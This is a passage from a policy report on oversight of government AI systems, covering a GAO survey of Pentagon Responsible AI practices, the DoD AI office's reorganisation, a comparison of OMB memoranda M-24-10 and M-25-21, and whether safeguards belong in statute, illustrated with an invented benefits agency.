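| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
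| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI principles | Four had none |

Almost every component had an oversight body or was setting one up, but three of the ten could not say whether anyone would monitor the system. Creating a committee is apparently easier than arranging for someone to check results every month. Some respondents also lacked the means to do the work. The Marine Corps said Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, and the Air Force said companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models.

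Ten cases can't represent the 378 the department had counted by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher. The survey ran from June to August 2025, mostly while the council was not meeting, so the answers might be better now. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staffing shortage, and the department agreed to both.

### What the reorganisation did and did not cause

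The missing charter is a better explanation for the gap in the council's meetings than the office's move. The council stopped meeting in late 2024, before the move and the change of president, and started again in the month the office moved. With no charter requiring a set number of meetings, officials could postpone each one for a sensible reason and never have to decide to close the council.

The restructuring probably kept posts empty, since officials gave it as a reason for not filling them. Another possible cause was the defence secretary's February 2025 ban on filling vacant civilian posts without his approval, which Air Force Times reported in *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. The ban was not specific to AI.

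The old structure had not been entirely clear either. In November 2024 the department's inspector general, DoD OIG, found that the AI office was late with key documents. As a result, others in the department did not know exactly what the office was responsible for, and there was confusion between the office and the chief information officer.

The office's acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying it had let the office concentrate on delivering AI and "move much more quickly". He may well be right about speed, but a faster office has more systems to examine, and the unit that checks safety has seven empty posts and few people to do the work.

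A reorganisation at the invented agency could do similar damage. Suppose the government merged it with the tax authority, and for nine months neither body compared the model's flags with the review results because each thought the other was doing it. If the supplier installed its faulty update at the start of that period, the model would wrongly flag 3,900 more people than the old version, compared with 800 more when the stopping rule was in force.

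Before any such merger, the agency should list every duty for each AI system and the post that will take it over, and the receiving official should sign for each one. The old holder stays responsible until the new one signs. Any hiring freeze should exempt the posts that can stop a system. If the new structure has no place for a monitoring post, the model should stay switched off until it does.

### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

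A new government can keep every office and still change what officials must do. The Biden administration set its rules for federal agencies in OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 just over a year later.

| Subject | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
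|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required, with 30 days' notice of a vacancy | The same |
| Governance board in large agencies | Must meet at least twice a year | Required, but with no set number of meetings |
| Inventory of uses | Every year | Every year |
| Public compliance plans | Every two years until 2036 | The same |
| Signature accepting the risk | Not required | Required |
| Human review of a running system | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible |
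| Telling people about an adverse decision involving AI | Required | Not required |
| Opting out in favour of a person | Required where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Only in pilots, where possible |
| Discrimination | Test for differences between groups, and stop if the agency cannot reduce the risk enough | Document likely effects on civil rights and watch for breaches of the law |
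| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt from the safeguards if limited and certified |

Most of the structure survived, along with testing, impact assessments, independent review and appeals. Both memoranda also use the "principal basis" test, though M-24-10 presumed a wider range of uses to be risky.

The signature was an improvement, but the new administration removed several duties owed directly to the people affected. Friedler (2026), who traces both memoranda to earlier work on civil rights harms from AI, regards these duties as civil rights protections. Langevin describes the change as a move from preventing discrimination to offering appeals afterwards.

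Losing the notice matters most for people like the invented agency's claimants. Under M-24-10, a similar American agency would generally have had to tell a claimant that AI had contributed to stopping her payment, and how to contact the agency. Under M-25-21, she may still be able to appeal, but she might not know that a model was involved or that its error rate was worth asking about.

Dropping the requirement to meet twice a year matters because the Pentagon's council lacked that kind of rule. The Small Business Administration's idle board shows how long an agency can go without a meeting.

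The replacement also reset the deadline. Agencies had to put M-24-10's safeguards in place by 1 December 2024, unless OMB gave them an extension. Four months after that date, M-25-21 gave them until 3 April 2026. An agency that had missed the first deadline gained another year to run the same system.

A policy can change while its name stays the same. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 kept the term "Responsible AI" but specified that it meant using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A new Responsible AI lead could not tell from the title which duties came with the job.

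Some of the surviving arrangements have end dates. The council of chief AI officers, which coordinates agencies' work, will close in April 2030 unless OMB's director extends it. M-25-21 has no end date of its own, but the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to update it every two years until 2036. Agencies' duty to publish compliance plans also ends that year. At least two more presidential elections will be held before then, so more changes are likely.

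### Statute or policy

The annual inventory shows the advantage of putting a duty in law. OMB bases it on the Advancing American AI Act and a 2020 executive order as well as on M-25-21. A president can quickly replace a memorandum but needs Congress to repeal an act. The duty to notify affected people rested only on M-24-10 and ended with it.

But the legal basis explains only part of what survived. M-24-10 created the role of chief AI officer to carry out an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, as GAO recounts, yet his administration kept the post. A government that wants to spread AI benefits from having an official in each agency who promotes it. It has less reason to keep a rule that makes agencies send letters inviting people to complain, so that kind of duty has more need of a statute.

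A statute does not guarantee compliance. Congress ordered a government-wide AI memorandum in 2020, but agencies did not get one until March 2024. In 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies because they had not met all the requirements in law and guidance. Langevin cites a study from the same year in which researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that the main federal AI rules required. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme broke the country's benefits law for years.

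Statutes can also preserve mistakes. In Britain, the government now thinks several legal duties in the senior managers regime add nothing to good conduct. For example, it wants to take the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities out of the act and let the regulators set their own. It consulted on removing these duties in July 2025 and decided to do so in April 2026, but it still has to find time for a bill in parliament. Some respondents wanted to keep the legal requirements, which they said stop firms from diluting people's responsibilities.

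Legislators should be even more careful with a technology that changes every few months. A 2020 act that prescribed tests for scoring models might be no help with AI agents.

The deeper objection to statute is that voters may choose a government that wants to use more AI and accept more errors, and officials appointed by the last government should not be able to stop it from doing so. This is a strong argument for leaving much of the detail to policy. But it does not apply to the duties to explain and repair, because a government can change its policy completely and still answer for what its agencies do. Those duties also help voters judge whether the new policy is working.

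A legislature could therefore put a short list of duties in law:

- keep a register and the records behind it;
- have a named post that can stop each system;
- tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, and let a person decide it afresh;
- correct every similar case after finding a fault;
- give auditors access to the records.

Policy would settle which tests to run, how often boards meet and how much error to accept. The law could require a government to publish its reasons when it drops a safeguard, and require the legislature to review the list of safeguards about every five years.

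Suppose a new minister at the invented agency lowers the stopping threshold from 15 percent to 10 percent. The faulty update, under which 12 percent of flags proved right, could then keep running and wrongly flag 13,200 people a year. The minister should be free to make that choice, but would have to sign the change and defend the new threshold in parliament.

The change should apply only to new flags. People the model flagged under the old threshold should keep the protections they had at the time.

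By convention, British ministers do not normally see the internal papers of a previous government of another party, so civil servants will have to look after the records of the old policy. The invented agency should keep the reasons for the old threshold in the model's file, separate from the minister's private papers, so that the next minister can read them before changing the threshold.
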